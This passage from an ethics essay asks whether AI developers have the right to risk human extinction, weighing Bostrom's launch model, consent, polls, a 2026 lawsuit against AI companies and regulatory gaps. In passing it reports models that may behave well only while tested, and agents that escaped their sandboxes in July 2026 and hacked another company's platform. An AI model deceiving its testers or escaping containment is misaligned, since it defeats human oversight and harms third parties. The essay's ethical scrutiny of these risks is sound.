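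The releases may not be independent. If developers use the same method to control all of them, surviving the first 20 is some evidence that the 21st will be safe. But it's weak evidence when the 21st is much more capable, because the method may work only on systems that are too weak to escape it.

Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model, and he thinks their present tests can't show this. No set of tests covers every situation a model will meet. A model that can recognise a test may also behave well only during the test, so testers can trust the results only if the model isn't deceiving them, which is one of the things they need to find out.

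### Would 97% deaths be acceptable?

In a footnote, Bostrom notes that p can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The simple model would then favour a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people, as long as the remaining 3% could expect to live another 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would call that monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should prefer it to the original gamble, a 97% chance that everyone dies, because it leaves about 240 million survivors who could have children.

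A defender of the model can say that it shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when a launch is acceptable. That's a fair reading of what Bostrom claims, but a developer would then need a further argument to establish a right to launch. A defender can also say that the certain deaths are worse because they're so unequal, since some people die so that others can live for centuries. People who care about equal outcomes may find that convincing, though it's odd to think that a disaster becomes more acceptable if it leaves no survivors.

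The objection also works at lower risks. In the model, a 20% chance of extinction is equivalent to killing 1.6 billion people for certain.

*Ex ante* contractualism supports developers more than it supported the plant's owner. If everyone's prospects improve, as every child's did in Frick's vaccine example, nobody has much of a complaint beforehand. But this holds only if the gains reach everyone. A successful launch might give rejuvenation only to people who could pay for it, and then the poor would have taken the same risk for much less.

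### Who gave AI companies the right?

Critics of AI companies ask who gave them the right to risk eight billion lives. One reply is that all moral decisions ultimately depend on what individuals find acceptable, that there may be no objective morality, and that a consequentialist needn't see much difference between causing deaths and allowing them.

This reply explains why the person giving it isn't troubled by the question, but it doesn't answer the question. As with the plant's owner, denying moral facts would leave a developer with no moral grounds to object if critics got a government to shut the laboratory. The question was also about authority, which matters to subjectivists too. A subjectivist who found a stranger repainting the kitchen would still want to know who gave him permission, even if the new colour was better.

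Doubting the moral difference between causing deaths and allowing them is more relevant, because if there is no difference, the 170,000 deaths that occur each day count fully against delay. But a consequentialist can still think it dangerous to let the developer who is most optimistic about a technology decide for everyone, since that developer is also the most likely to have underestimated the risk.

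In another version of the dispute, defenders of rapid AI development say that a government that forces AI companies to slow down harms the sick, just as someone who stops a surgeon at gunpoint harms the patient. Their opponents reply that a patient can sue a surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation, but nobody can sue a scientist for retiring early and never discovering a cure. They add that most people would blame a patient's death on the disease, not on whoever slowed the research.

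Legal liability and common opinion are at most evidence here. Liability is poor evidence because human extinction would obviously be a harm, yet it would leave nobody to sue. Common opinion about blame is a little better because it fits a distinction many moral theories draw anyway. But it doesn't make the deaths of people waiting for a cure unimportant, and a regulator who delays the cure should still count them.

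The surgeon example depends on the surgeon being entitled to operate. Suppose the surgeon was about to save you by taking a kidney from an unwilling stranger. If someone stopped the operation, you would die, but they wouldn't have wronged you, because you had no claim to that kidney. Developers who want to save the sick by endangering everyone else are in a similar position to this surgeon unless they already have permission to impose the risk, and the comparison with the gunman can't show that they have it.

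### Natural law and the race to build it

AI developers have a stronger case under natural law than the plant's owner does. Writing software is neutral in itself, developers don't intend anyone's death, and extinction isn't their means of curing disease. They therefore meet the first three conditions of double effect. Their reason for accepting the danger could also be much more serious than saving $15 million.

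A developer would find it harder to satisfy the rule that people should get the good effect without the bad one if they can. A slower programme might produce the same cures at less risk, though more people would die before the cures arrived. Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that it might make sense to put off the launch for 50 years if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. So a developer who justifies the risk by the benefit to the sick also has a reason to support ordinary research on ageing.

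The Golden Rule applies even between rival countries. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Donald Trump has resisted a slowdown because he worries that China will gain an advantage. A developer who would be horrified if a foreign laboratory took a 10% risk with American lives can't fairly claim a right to take the same risk with foreign lives.

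The developer may answer that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so one company's restraint would save nobody. If that's true, stopping alone does less good. But that is a reason for everyone to stop together, and a company that relies on this argument can't consistently lobby against an agreement that would bind its rivals too. According to Ortutay and Sanders, some leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

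### What the polls say

Developers can't claim that most Americans are on their side. In the Associated Press-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said too slow. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

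The answers depend on the wording. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival", but someone who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 could agree with that. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Opinion also differs by party, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

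All these polls date from September and October 2026, after AI systems had broken out of a test and attacked another company's website, so respondents may have been reacting to the same news. But that news can't fully explain the results, because Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March, months before the attack.

Pollsters didn't mention a probability of extinction in any of these questions, or ask what would make it worth accepting. They also surveyed only Americans, who are about 4% of the people at risk. So the polls are modest evidence that developers are going too fast, but they are no evidence that anyone has authorised them to continue. A more useful poll would ask people in many countries whether they would accept Bostrom's trade, with the odds and possible benefits stated. In *Full speed ahead!*, a 2026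 reply to Bostrom, Häggström predicts that the average person would think the questioner was on drugs. He may well be right, but he hasn't tested this prediction with a poll.

### Lawsuits and gaps in the law

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies are breaking California's law on business practices. The practices it calls unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The nonprofits want a judge to freeze the most advanced AI work. No court had ruled when Bot Mutiny reported on the case the next day.

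Much of the complaint consists of the companies' own warnings. It quotes Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime. It also cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. That figure isn't an estimate of extinction, since a future could go very badly with most people still alive. But the warnings make it hard for the companies to claim they didn't foresee the danger. Warning people about a risk also isn't the same as asking their permission to impose it.

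The complaint adds that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. This rules out Nozick's idea of crossing people's boundaries and compensating them afterwards, because the company couldn't pay for a very large disaster, and after extinction there would be nobody to compensate.

If the nonprofits lose, it may only be because a law on unfair business practices doesn't cover this kind of risk. Laws against reckless endangerment and public nuisance might seem more suitable, but courts are more comfortable applying them to conduct like something that has already killed people. Waiting for such an example is a poor way to deal with extinction, because no one would survive it.

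Legislators can act earlier, but their rules require so little that an AI company can't justify much by citing its compliance. The United States has no federal law that makes developers prove a model is safe before they build it. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of the most powerful general-purpose models, but it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A dangerous system could escape during that period. According to the complaint, this happened on a small scale in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their supposedly protected environments and hacked another company's platform.

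Neither the US nor the EU has set a maximum acceptable chance of extinction. HSE's limit for industrial disasters, a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of killing 50 or more people, suggests what one might look like. Aaronson's 2%, spread over ten years, would be about ten times that chance each year, with eight billion lives at risk. The comparison shows how far 2% is from anything a regulator has approved. It doesn't prove that 2% is too high, because the possible benefits of superintelligence are also much larger than those of an oil terminal.

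### Asking the world

In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström argues that developers should have the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population" before they build superintelligence. He rejects requiring unanimity, which would give everyone a veto and amount to a ban. He also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. The comparison with surgery makes this a serious omission, because a surgeon has to ask a conscious patient before operating, however good the odds.

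Häggström's other complaint is that Bostrom counts people's well-being but mostly ignores what they want. Many parents would refuse a gamble that raised their own life expectancy, because they want their children to outlive them and humanity to continue. Defenders of Bostrom can point out that voters rarely make sacrifices for distant generations, but people who don't care about those generations can still object to everybody dying in 2030.

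A vote would be fairer here than in the town where the wind blew the fumes over the east side, because extinction would kill those who voted for the risk as well as those who voted against it. It would be less fair in other ways. Children, who have the most years to lose, couldn't vote. Voters also couldn't correct a mistake at the next election, which seems a good reason to require more than a bare majority.

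The sick and the old could object that a majority vote for delay condemns them to death. Their complaint should count, and it's the main reason not to treat a pause as harmless. But delay would leave them facing the illnesses they already have, whereas launching advanced AI would impose a new danger on people who refused it.

No institution can hold such a vote, and Häggström admits that well-informed voters haven't even had a national election centred on AI risk. Governments could act for their citizens through a treaty, though many governments don't answer to voters. A treaty would be a weaker form of consent than Häggström wants, but much stronger than a company board's decision.

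Until something like that exists, developers have no right to impose the risk, even if Bostrom's numbers are correct. But the longest possible delay isn't necessarily the right policy, because delay also leads to deaths. The benefit of the doubt given to the residents therefore doesn't automatically apply here, and a public authority would have to judge how much safety each extra year was adding. Bostrom's own advice depends on someone being able to stop at the last moment, when the tests are most informative. He says any developer's current lead is only a few months, so a company that paused alone would soon lose it. So even on his view, someone other than the competitors must be able to tell them all to wait.
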